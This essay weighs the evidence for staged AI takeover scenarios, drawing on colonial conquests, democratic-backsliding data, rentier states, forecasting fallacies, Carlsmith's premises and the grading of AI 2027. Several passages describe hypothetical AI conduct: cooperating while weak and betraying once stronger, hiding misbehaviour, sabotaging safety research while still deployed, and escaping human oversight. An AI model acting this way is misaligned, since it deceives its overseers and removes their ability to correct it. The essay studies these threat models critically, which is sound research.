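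This objection applies only to the most dramatic version of the story, in which 500 men overpower millions. Kokotajlo's own argument depends on the alliances. The Tlaxcalans, Cortés's main allies, had good reasons to want the Aztecs gone, and after the victory the Spaniards broke their treaties with the Tlaxcalans. Bostrom expects a treacherous AI to follow the same order, cooperating while it is the weaker party and betraying once it has become the stronger. The conquest shows that people have taken over in this way, and that capable leaders have failed to see it coming.

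#### The choice of cases

Kokotajlo denies having cherry-picked the cases, arguing that three such conquests from one small region within a few decades can hardly be luck and that the conquistadors did not have "many failed attempts and a few successes". Kokotajlo knew about Cortés and Pizarro, predicted a third case from about the same time, and then found Afonso.

However, searching for a third successful conqueror doesn't show how many others failed. Pánfilo de Narváez, who led the force sent to arrest Cortés in 1520, landed in Florida in 1528 with several hundred men, and only four of those who marched inland survived. Afonso himself failed to take Aden in 1513. The last Maya kingdom held out against the Spanish until 1697.

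Suppose that five of 50 expeditions succeeded, and that all five had local allies. The accounts of those five would be the same whether 30 of the failed expeditions also had allies or only five did. But an expedition with allies would have had a one in seven chance of success in the first case and a one in two chance in the second.

The failures may strengthen part of the argument. Florida had no emperor whom Narváez could take hostage, and the Maya had many rulers. Perhaps a small group can take over a centralised state more easily than a scattered population, because the state already has a system for making people obey. That would matter for AI, but it's a guess from a handful of cases.

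Any one of the three cases is enough to show that a small group can sometimes conquer a large society. But even together, they don't show how likely this is, or that an attacker who completes one step will usually complete the next.

### The order in which democracies weaken

Political scientists have much better data on how elected leaders gain too much power. In 2016 Nancy Bermeo distinguished six forms of "backsliding", or decline in democracy. Some are abrupt. Soldiers may overthrow the government, a president may suspend the constitution, or officials may falsify the count on election day. Bermeo argued that these three had become rarer since the Cold War. Three others had become more prominent:

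- coups whose leaders promise to restore democracy;
- manipulation long before election day, such as keeping rivals off the ballot;
- *executive aggrandizement*, in which elected leaders weaken the institutions that check them, usually by legal means.

Executive aggrandizement is the closest political counterpart to a gradual takeover. *Institutional Order in Episodes of Autocratization* (Sato, Lundstedt and colleagues, 2022) examines whether it and other kinds of democratic decline follow an order. The study covers all 69 completed periods of decline in democracies between 1900 and 2021 in V-Dem's records, leaving out 12 that were still under way. Democracy broke down in 62 of the 69 and survived in seven.

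They followed 31 indicators and grouped them by who holds the government to account. *Horizontal* accountability comes from courts and legislatures, *diagonal* accountability from the media and civil society, and *vertical* accountability from voters and parties through elections. Earlier work by the political scientist Juan Linz suggested that diagonal accountability would weaken first, as governments restricted civil liberties to fight extremists, and that horizontal and then vertical accountability would follow.

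Sato and colleagues compared the indicators in pairs, a method that Edgell, Boese and colleagues (2021) had applied to 371 periods in which autocracies became freer. They found that horizontal accountability usually weakened first, then diagonal, then vertical, and that the right to vote was among the last things to be lost. This is partly the reverse of how democracy grows, since checks by courts and legislatures tended to develop late in the periods covered by *Chains in episodes of democratization*.

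The order varied by country and period. In countries with more democratic experience, the media and civil society tended to weaken earlier, perhaps because the courts and legislatures were harder to attack. Since 1994, horizontal and vertical accountability have tended to weaken earlier than in previous periods. *How Autocratization Unfolds* (Sato, Lundstedt and colleagues, 2025) found the same overall order in a revised set of 63 declines up to 2022.

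A weakness of the 2022 comparison is that it treats indicators with higher scores as declining later. Suppose courts start at 3 out of 4 and elections at 4, and both lose a point a year for two years. Elections score higher throughout, so the method ranks them as declining later, although both fell at the same time. Sato and colleagues checked that starting scores did not explain the differences between historical periods, but those scores could still have affected the general order.

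Even if the order is right, it does little to predict how a decline will end, because it was nearly the same whether democracy survived or broke down. Legislative oversight, parliamentary investigations and the independence of election officials did tend to weaken earlier in countries where democracy broke down, and Sato and colleagues suggest treating these as warning signs. But democracy survived in only seven countries, so two or three unusual ones could produce such a difference.

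Sato and colleagues also don't claim to have shown that one loss causes the next. It could, since a leader who controls the courts can close a newspaper without losing a lawsuit. But a recession or a war could weaken both the courts and the press, and the study's method doesn't account for such outside causes.

### How often decline ends in breakdown

How often countries reach the last stage is a separate question from the order of the stages. *How democracies prevail* (Boese, Edgell and colleagues, 2021) measures both how often democracies start to decline and how often those that have started break down. Between 1900 and 2019, 96 declines began in 64 countries. Democracies that were not already declining had a combined 4,374 years in which a decline could have started, so the chance of one starting in a given democracy in any one year was about 2%.

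Democracies fared much worse once a decline had started. Of the 84 declines that had ended by 2019, 19 (23%) ended with democracy intact and the other 77% ended in breakdown. Takeover scenarios lack this kind of figure, which covers countries that reached the earlier stage, including those that never reached the later one.

The 77% breakdown rate applies only to substantial declines. Boese and colleagues count a decline only if a country eventually loses at least 0.10 on an index of electoral democracy that runs from 0 to 1. Suppose 200 democracies start to slip, and half of them recover before losing that much. If 77 of the other 100 break down, the rate is 77% by this definition but 38.5% for all the countries that slipped. A country whose government has just passed one bad law therefore isn't necessarily headed for a decline that large.

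The figure also depends on the version of the data. In the later version that Sato and colleagues used, 62 of 69 declines (90%) ended in breakdown. Both groups used V-Dem data and shared two members, so the gap between 77% and 90% shows how much definitions and revised scores can change the result.

The two stages also seem to have different causes. Richer democracies were less likely to start declining, but once a decline had started, wealth was not associated with survival. Having democratic neighbours was associated with surviving a decline but not with avoiding one. Strong courts and long democratic experience were associated with both avoiding and surviving a decline. If the same is true of AI, a safeguard that keeps an institution from becoming dependent on it may not help the institution end that dependence.

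Some countries skip the gradual stages. Mali held elections for twenty years and was known as one of Africa's model democracies before soldiers overthrew its government in 2012. Other countries begin to decline but turn back. South Korea's democracy declined from 2008 to 2016 but survived, and Youngs notes that a small number of countries have dramatically reversed course. To find out what protects a country, van Lit compares declining democracies with real countries that did not decline and whose institutions differed in only one respect. Studies rarely make this comparison, and no one has made it for organisations that depend on AI.

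### Disputes over the measurements

Researchers dispute how much democracy has declined recently. Kaufman (2025) calls the net loss of democracies "relatively modest". The number of countries that Freedom House rates as free fell from 90 in 2013 to 84 in 2023, and V-Dem's count of democracies fell from 96 in 2016 to 90 in 2022. These net losses are compatible with the 36 breakdowns that Boese and colleagues count since the early 1990s, because other countries became democracies in the meantime.

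A deeper dispute concerns the experts whose judgements make up much of V-Dem's data. The political scientists Andrew Little and Anne Meng looked at measures that don't depend on expert judgement, such as how often ruling parties lose elections, and found little sign that democracy had declined worldwide in recent years. They suggested that experts might have become more pessimistic after so much news about threats to democracy. V-Dem researchers replied that leaders can seriously damage democracy without changing such simple counts, and that they found little evidence that their experts had grown more pessimistic.

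The dispute could extend to the order of decline as well as its size. An expert who has read that would-be autocrats attack the courts first may notice trouble there sooner than elsewhere. Dated events, such as the day a government dismissed its judges or closed a broadcaster, would be a useful check on the order experts report.

Even so, this research comes closer to a sequence backed by evidence than anything on AI takeovers. It has a definition of when decline starts, a nearly complete list of cases, dated records and a count of the countries that escaped breakdown. Researchers have found a plausible order and a high rate of breakdown, but they still don't know how far each loss causes the next.

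### Do states serve citizens because they need them?

One premise of gradual disempowerment is that states look after citizens largely because they need them. Researchers can test this premise without any AI. *Gradual disempowerment* gives the example of the *rentier state*, which gets its income from sources such as oil and depends less on its citizens. A government funded by taxes from AI companies might behave similarly.

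In 2001 the political scientist Michael Ross compared countries and found that those relying more on oil exports tended to be less democratic, even after he allowed for differences such as income. He proposed three reasons. Governments with oil money can keep taxes low and spend generously, so people demand less say in government. They can also pay for stronger security forces. And oil wealth may not bring the education and new kinds of work that help people organise.

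Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo objected in 2011 that such comparisons can mislead, because a country may have been autocratic long before anyone found oil there. They followed countries over much longer periods, in some cases back to the 19th century, and asked whether each became less democratic as its oil income grew. In general, countries did not, and some results suggested that they became slightly more democratic.

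In 2014 Jørgen Juel Andersen and Ross replied that Haber and Menaldo had averaged over two eras. Until the 1970s, foreign companies controlled much of the world's oil and took a large part of the profits. Governments then nationalised the industry and collected far more of the profits themselves. When Andersen and Ross looked at the later period separately, oil again seemed to make a transition to democracy less likely.

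Their reply fits the claim about dependence fairly well, because oil mattered once it freed *governments* from needing their citizens' money. But dividing the data after seeing the first results makes it easier to find a pattern, and much else changed in the oil states during the 1970s. The evidence is also mostly about autocracies that fail to become democratic. Norway was already a stable democracy when it struck oil in 1969, and it remains one. It may be the better comparison for established democracies that receive large AI revenues, though one country can't settle the question.

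Being needed is also not enough to give people influence. In Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, foreign workers do most of the work and have few political rights, while citizens, whose labour the state needs much less, receive generous benefits. Slave economies depended on people who had no political power. Work gives people leverage only if they can safely refuse it, so the right to strike or resign may matter as much as the number of jobs that AI leaves to humans.

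Oil money also doesn't replace people the way AI might. An oil state still needs soldiers and officials, and they can refuse orders. Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge that every harmful system in history has relied on humans, which left people some influence and helped to bring such systems down. Oil states are therefore evidence of what happens when a government needs less of its citizens' money, but not when it no longer needs people at all.

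### From human takeovers to AI

A pattern among people can also apply to AI if its cause doesn't depend on the actors being human. Trade winds moved both Portuguese and Dutch ships because both had sails, but they wouldn't move a submarine. Whether a mechanism applies to AI therefore depends on what the actors needed in order to use it, and whether an AI would have it.

Cortés and Clive used divisions among the people they conquered. To do this, they needed something to offer each side and allies who believed they could control the newcomer afterwards. An AI system could meet both conditions. Rival companies, parties and armies already want help from AI, and each may fear the others more than it fears the system. This parallel seems to be the strongest historical support for takeover scenarios. But Cortés also had his own soldiers, and his allies couldn't switch him off. An AI system would,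 at least at first, depend on people or machines that others might still control. Unlike Cortés or Clive, though, it could copy itself and work for every side at once.

The East India Company's cycle of taxes and soldiers depended on its ability to own money and command an army. AI systems have no legal right to do either, but the companies that build them can own money, and governments can do both. The Company's closest modern counterpart may therefore be an AI company rather than its models. Research on democratic decline is similarly limited as evidence about AI systems, because the leaders who weakened courts were people seeking power for themselves. Such leaders might succeed more often if they could replace disobedient officials with AI. Both cases support the fear that a few people will use AI to take power more than the fear that AI systems will take it from everyone.

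The largest difference between past takeovers and one by AI is that human conquerors have always needed other humans. Most of the East India Company's soldiers were Indian throughout its rule. In 1857 many of them mutinied, and the rebellion that followed led the British government to abolish the Company's rule the next year. An army of machines might never rebel, in which case past takeovers make a future one look easier to undo than it would be, and further historical research can't show by how much.

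## What forecasts can show about the order of stages

A scenario describes a course of events, and a forecast adds a date or probability that people can later check. *AI 2027* does both, so people can check its early stages long before its late ones. No machine takeover has ever happened, so readers may give these early results too much weight as evidence for the whole sequence.

### Why detail makes a story convincing

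In July 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman questioned 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul, most of them professional analysts. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another group estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland *and* the two powers would suspend relations. The first group's average estimate was 0.14%, and the second group's was 0.47%.

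Those answers can't both be right, because every future with both an invasion and a suspension of relations is also a future with a suspension. Tversky and Kahneman called this mistake the *conjunction fallacy*. The invasion gave the forecasters a reason for the suspension, which made it easier to imagine. In *Conjunction Fallacy*, Eliezer Yudkowsky applies the lesson to futurists, whose predictions become less probable with every detail they add.

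People can make the same mistake with takeover scenarios. "AI systems take over by 2040" must be at least as likely as "companies automate AI research, lose oversight of their models, and the models take over by 2040". Many people will still find the longer version easier to believe, because each step explains the next.

Specifying the order of the steps also makes a forecast less likely to be true. Suppose there is a 40% chance that, by 2035, AI will do most AI research and companies will have lost effective oversight of it. Suppose also that, if both happen, there is a 75% chance that the automation comes first. The probability that both happen in that order is then 30%. If there is an 80% chance that, in that case, the automation helped cause the loss of oversight, the causal claim has a probability of 24%. A reader who thinks the two events are 40% likely may well give the causal claim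 the same probability.

People judge combined events more accurately when they count cases. Tversky and Kahneman asked students what percentage of men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were both over 55 and had had one. Nearly two-thirds gave a higher figure for the second group, even though it is part of the first. When the students were asked how many men out of 100 instead, only a quarter made this mistake. A reader of a takeover scenario could likewise imagine 100 futures and ask how many still match the scenario after each step.

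But the conjunction fallacy concerns only the likelihood of the whole story. The details of *AI 2027* make that particular scenario less likely than an AI takeover of some kind, and we can't infer from them whether a takeover is likely.

### Carlsmith's six premises

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith set out six premises about the period up to 2070. He gave each a probability, assuming the earlier ones were true, and multiplied these probabilities to estimate how likely the ending was.

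| Premise | Probability, given the earlier premises | Probability of all premises so far |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build highly capable AI systems that make plans and understand power | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| It is much harder to build ones that won't seek power in unintended ways than ones that will but still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
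| Some systems in use seek power and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| This power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers nearly everyone | 40% | 5.4% |
| That is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith would add a percentage point or two for cases that don't quite fit the premises. In May 2022 Carlsmith raised the overall estimate to more than 10%. Modest changes to the premises' probabilities can have that effect, since setting the first five to 75, 92, 46, 75 and 46% gives about 10%. When Carlsmith tried low and high values for all the premises, the result ranged from about 1% to about 40%.

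The numbered premises are conditions that must all hold by 2070, not a sequence of dated stages. The third compares the difficulty of two engineering tasks, and the sixth is a value judgement. Companies could also have strong incentives to build such systems long before they knew how.

Only the step from the fourth premise to the fifth closely resembles a transition in a staged scenario. Carlsmith gives it 40%, because there is a large gap between a trillion dollars of damage, roughly six Hurricane Katrinas, and the loss of all human power. After serious incidents, governments might ban some systems and companies might recall others, much as nuclear accidents contributed to the decline of nuclear power. But competition could prevent such a response, and some systems might hide their misbehaviour. These reasons are sensible, but the 40% is a judgement because there are no cases of this step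 to count, whereas the 77% breakdown rate for declining democracies came from counting 84 cases.

### The multiple-stage fallacy

In August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to get through to win the Republican presidential nomination. Silver gave Trump at best a 50% chance at each stage, or about 2% overall. By late March 2016 Trump had passed four. Silver's figures implied a 25% chance of passing the other two, while prediction markets gave Trump a 75% chance of winning the nomination, which he did.

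Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy*, which quotes Yudkowsky's advice never to reason this way, uses the case to explain what goes wrong. People set conditional probabilities too low because they fail to imagine how different the world would be if the earlier stages had happened. A candidate who has survived four stages, for example, is probably stronger than the forecaster thought. People also forget other routes to the same outcome. And because they tend to choose middling probabilities, a sceptic can make almost anything look unlikely by listing more stages.

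Ignoring how the probability of one step depends on the others can cause a large error. Suppose there is a 50% chance that advanced AI is hard to control. If it is, each of three dangerous steps independently has a 90% chance of happening, and if it isn't, each has a 10% chance. Each step then has a 50% chance overall, and multiplying those overall chances gives 12.5% for all three. The correct figure is 36.5%, because the steps tend to happen together or not at all. If the first two have already happened, the chance of the third is 89%.

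Yudkowsky's other example was the programmer Jeff Kaufman's estimate of the chance that cryonics (freezing the dead in the hope of reviving them) would work. In *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016), Kaufman replied that his probabilities had been conditional all along. He added that businesses often use the method to estimate what share of potential customers will buy, and that it works much better than guessing the final figure directly. That is a fair defence of the method, but a business can measure how many customers it loses at each stage, and neither Carlsmith nor anyone else writing about AI takeover can make a comparable measurement.

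Carlsmith knew about these dangers and also tried a version with three premises, with probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%. The result was again about 5%, which suggests that the estimate didn't depend on the number of premises. But Carlsmith admits to being used to thinking in terms of the original six, so this is a weak check.

Which side is right depends on whether the claim is about one staged scenario or about any AI takeover. Multiplying the conditional probabilities of the stages gives the probability of that one scenario, since every stage has to happen. As Carlsmith acknowledges, the product is only a lower bound on the probability of any takeover, because a takeover could also happen by other routes. Both estimates are only as accurate as the conditional probabilities used.

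Relying on other routes has a drawback, though, because the more ways there are to reach a takeover, the less any one sequence helps a government know what to watch for. *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* describes how counting routes can also inflate the estimated risk. If someone lists 20 separate routes and gives each a 2% chance when 0.5% would be right, the total comes to 40% instead of 10%.

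### Grading AI 2027

In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026), the AI Futures Project checked its own forecasts and concluded that quantitative progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace and that most of the qualitative predictions were on schedule.

The graders estimated how fast reality had moved compared with the story for each of 15 quantitative predictions. The mean of these estimates is 75% and the median is 84%. But seven of the predictions were about computing power, which the graders thought deserved less weight, so they combined the predictions within each category before combining the categories. This gave figures between 58% and 66%. Their reason is sensible, but the choice of method changes the overall figure by up to 26 percentage points.

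The individual results varied widely. *AI 2027* predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test in which AI fixes real software problems, would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5%. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, above the predicted $18 billion. The length of coding task that AI could handle grew at 104% of the pace predicted by the original model's central path, or 66% of the pace predicted by the curve on the published graph, which contained an error.

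A figure for pace can't reveal a wrong order, because it measures only how fast the world is moving through the story, on the assumption that the world is following it. AI Futures Project says to check first whether events are "veering off in a different direction entirely", but that check is a matter of judgement. The February grades also cover only 2025, when the story mostly extended existing trends. The stages in which AI drives its own development and people lose oversight of it come later in the story.

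In an exercise that the research group Epoch AI analysed with AI Futures Project and others, 421 people forecast AI developments in 2025. Their median forecasts were close to the actual results on most benchmarks, but they expected three leading AI companies to have combined annualised revenue of $16 billion, and the actual figure was $30.4 billion. They also expected 2% of Americans to name computers or technological advances as the country's most important problem, about three times the actual share. These forecasters were less accurate about AI's effects on the world than about benchmark scores, and the late stages of a takeover scenario are all effects on the world.

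### Wrong order or wrong dates?

In spring 2026, someone who works on AI projects in Hamburg and has no connection to AI Futures Project published a tracker of 53 predictions from *AI 2027*. It lists 14 as confirmed, three as ahead of schedule and ten as on track, a total of 27, or 51%. It lists the rest as behind (four), "emerging" (13) or not yet testable (nine).

The tracker's author noticed in these results that most of the predicted capabilities were arriving late, while several predicted developments in security, safety and government were arriving early. The main example was Claude Mythos Preview, which found thousands of previously unknown security flaws in software. The author matched this to Agent-2, a model that the story places in early 2027, and concluded that the risks were arriving before the capabilities that were supposed to produce them.

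Finding security flaws is itself a capability, so the example shows that one ability developed faster than another, which is not a problem for the scenario's order. The 421 forecasters made a similar mistake about 2025. They expected best scores of 62% on a test of hacking skills and 88% on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, but the actual scores were 82% and about 81%. This is independent evidence that hacking ability exceeded expectations while coding scores fell short.

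Whether Mythos Preview was early also depends on which passage of the story it is compared with. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, had contributed a more cautious forecast to the original project. Its *AI 2027 Update* (2026) matches the model's hacking to a passage in which Agent-1 becomes a good hacker in late 2025 as a side effect of learning to code. On that reading, the prediction came true a few months late. One person approves every status in the tracker, so nobody knows how often a second person would agree. Two people could grade the 53 predictions separately to find out.

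Even if the tracker's match is right, events can come earlier or later than predicted and still keep their order. The story puts the 85% coding score in mid-2025 and Agent-2's hacking in January 2027. If the score had come eight months late and the hacking nine months early, they would have happened in February and April 2026, still in the predicted order. Most of what the tracker found therefore looks like errors in dates rather than order.

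There is better evidence against one link in the story, where AI-accelerated research helps to produce Agent-2. Anthropic's researchers reported no significant help from AI in the advances behind Mythos Preview. If that model's hacking skills belong at the Agent-2 stage, then AI-accelerated research did not have to come first.

Another stage seems not to have happened at all. In the story, China has merged its AI projects into one national effort by mid-2026. In August 2026, Kokotajlo and colleagues thought this had probably not occurred, and FutureSearch had already noted how small a part China was playing. The missing merger matters because competition with China is the main reason the fictional committee keeps using a model it suspects of sabotage. One index put Chinese companies about four months behind, so they might still exert the same pressure without a national project, in which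 case the merger was an unnecessary detail. Otherwise, the committee would have much less reason to keep using the model.

Some matches between the story and reality are loose. In the story, the leading company sidelines people sympathetic to AI safety in May 2027. FutureSearch compares this with the Pentagon's decision in February 2026 to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk. Both involve politics and AI safety, but a government acting against a company is a different event from a company sidelining its own staff. Such loose matching makes a scenario look more accurate than it was, and can make events look early when they don't belong to any stage of the story.

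### How the forecasts have moved

During 2025, Kokotajlo delayed his median forecast for the arrival of a superhuman coder to 2029, and Eli Lifland, another contributor, delayed his to around 2032. In April 2026, both moved their forecasts about a year and a half earlier, partly because AI systems were handling longer tasks sooner than expected. FutureSearch moved its forecast from 2032 to 2031.

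In its next update, on 16 August, AI Futures Project estimated progress at roughly 70 to 90% of the pace in *AI 2027*, up from 65% in February. Part of the increase may come from a change in what it counted, because the new figure leaves out some old predictions, including the badly wrong ones about mid-2025 benchmark scores.

The August update also introduced a simpler way to forecast an *automated coder*, which is AI so good that a leading company would rather lose its human programmers than stop using AI for coding. The method starts from how much AI speeds up programming now. Kokotajlo's median estimates were that AI made coding twice as fast, that the extra speed (the speed-up minus one) doubled every five months, and that an automated coder would need a speed-up of 20 times. The extra speed must then grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date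 of about May 2028. If the speed-up in August was only 1.2 times, the extra speed must grow from 0.2 to 19, and the date moves to about May 2029.

Kokotajlo got nearly the same answer from two other methods, one using revenue and the other the length of tasks, and this agreement made him more confident. But he supplied the estimates for all three methods, so they are less independent than they look. His colleague Brendan Halstead gave a 60% chance of an automated coder by January 2030 and 80% by January 2035.

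All these dates now assume that development goes as fast as is technically feasible. Previously, the forecasters were unclear about whether they allowed for governments slowing it down. The new assumption makes the forecasts easier to interpret, but it also excludes one of the main ways people might stop one stage from leading to the next.

By late November, AI Futures Project had issued no newer timelines update, but METR had published its estimate that the pace at Anthropic had doubled. On Cotra's model, that requires algorithms to improve about three times as fast, which is the speed-up *AI 2027* gives Agent-2 in January 2027. So research acceleration at one company may be roughly on the story's original schedule, although the uncertainty is large.

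### Early success and late stages

FutureSearch wrote that the accuracy of the early parts made it think the later parts were more likely to start happening. It was right to raise its estimate, but the right size of the increase depends on how likely the early parts were to come true even if the late stages were not coming.

Suppose someone gives the full scenario, including the takeover, a 20% chance. The remaining 80% goes to a rival account in which AI also advances quickly but people keep control. If the full scenario is true, the early stages have an 80% chance of happening as described, and if the rival is true, they have a 70% chance. The early stages then happen. The new probability of the full scenario is

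(0.20 × 0.80) ÷ (0.20 × 0.80 + 0.80 × 0.70) = 0.16 ÷ 0.72 ≈ 22%.

The scenario passed its test, which should raise belief in it by about two percentage points. Only an observation that is much more likely under one account than the other can move belief much further. For example, a company might catch its best model sabotaging safety research and keep using it anyway. If this had a 50% chance under the full scenario and a 5% chance under the rival, observing it should raise belief in the full scenario from 22% to about 74%.

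Counting successful predictions can greatly overstate the evidence for a scenario. The tracker's 27 successes are far from independent, because faster chips and more investment would make many of the predictions come true together, with or without a takeover at the end. Treating them as 27 independent tests, each favouring the scenario by 80 to 70, would wrongly raise a 20% belief in it to about 90%.

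The early stages are strong evidence against a plateau in AI progress. Suppose a reader gave the full scenario 20%, fast progress without a takeover 40%, and a plateau 40%, and thought the early stages had only a 10% chance of happening if there was a plateau. Once they happen, the full scenario rises to 33%, mostly because a plateau becomes less likely. Fast progress without a takeover also rises, to 58%, and remains well ahead.

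The two endings of *AI 2027* share every event up to the committee's vote, so even exactly correct predictions of those events would not be evidence for one ending over the other.

### What surveys of experts add

Since there is so little evidence about late stages, one could ask specialists which scenario they find most likely. *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* (Clarke, Carlier and Schuett, 2021) reports a survey sent to 135 AI safety and governance researchers in August 2020, 75 of whom replied. Respondents assumed that AI had caused a catastrophe and divided the probability among five scenarios and "other". On average, they gave three of the leading takeover scenarios 16 to 18% each.

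The median estimate was between 10% and 12.5% for each of the five scenarios, and 20% for "other". Although these medians were similar, individual respondents disagreed widely. Every scenario had at least one respondent who gave it 70% or more, while 77% of respondents gave at least one scenario 5% or less. Respondents' median confidence was 2 on a scale from 0 to 6.

These answers are a reason to plan for more than one sequence, but they aren't evidence about the order of stages within any sequence. A researcher could consider a scenario likely but expect half of its stages to come in a different order, and Clarke and colleagues didn't ask about the order. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reports that there is still too little data on which scenarios experts find plausible, and that the experts least familiar with AI safety were the least worried about catastrophe.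 This may be because the arguments persuade people who study them, or because worried people are more likely to study them.

The newer *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines* has the same limits. It covers 59 people who attended a meeting on existential risk in 2026. That February, they gave a median probability of 25% to human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100, with answers from 5% to 95%. The question combined two outcomes that can come about in very different ways, and some respondents thought permanent disempowerment much more likely than extinction. The organisers had also invited people who already worked on these risks, and one critic guessed that the invitees represented about 30% of thinking on the subject.

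Surveys can come closer to the question by asking how one stage affects the chance of another. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), forecasters estimated the likelihood of harms such as large losses from cybercrime, or one of the ten biggest economies sliding into authoritarianism. For many of the questions, they had to assume a particular course of AI progress. If they give a harm a 10% chance with slow progress and 25% with fast progress, they are claiming that the earlier stage, fast progress, makes the later one, the harm, more likely. The claim is still an opinion, but people can begin to score it once they know how fast AI progressed and whether the harm occurred.

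In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) warn that someone who is good at short-term predictions, such as next year's test scores, may still be poor at long-term ones, such as when AI will match human intelligence. They cite an analysis of 95 older predictions about AI, in which experts' forecasts looked no different from those of non-experts. Forecasts of a takeover are even harder to learn from, because nobody has ever been able to check one.

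### Forecasts that change what happens

Sarma and colleagues also point out that a forecast can change the events it describes. Moore's Law began as an observation about how quickly computer chips were improving. Chip companies then planned around it, because each expected to fall behind if it missed the target, and this helped keep the prediction true.

Takeover forecasts could likewise lead governments to race or to show restraint, and AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, openly hopes for restraint. In July 2026 it published a plan for avoiding disaster, and in September Kokotajlo testified to a US Senate subcommittee.

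If such efforts succeed, the later stages may never arrive, but forecasters shouldn't be able to excuse every failed forecast by saying that their warning worked. Sarma and colleagues recommend forecasts that depend on what decision-makers do. A forecaster might say in advance that a company using AI for most of its research has a 60% chance of losing effective oversight within two years if it admits no outside inspectors, and a 20% chance if it admits them. With enough companies in each group, people could check both numbers, whether or not anyone had listened to the warning.
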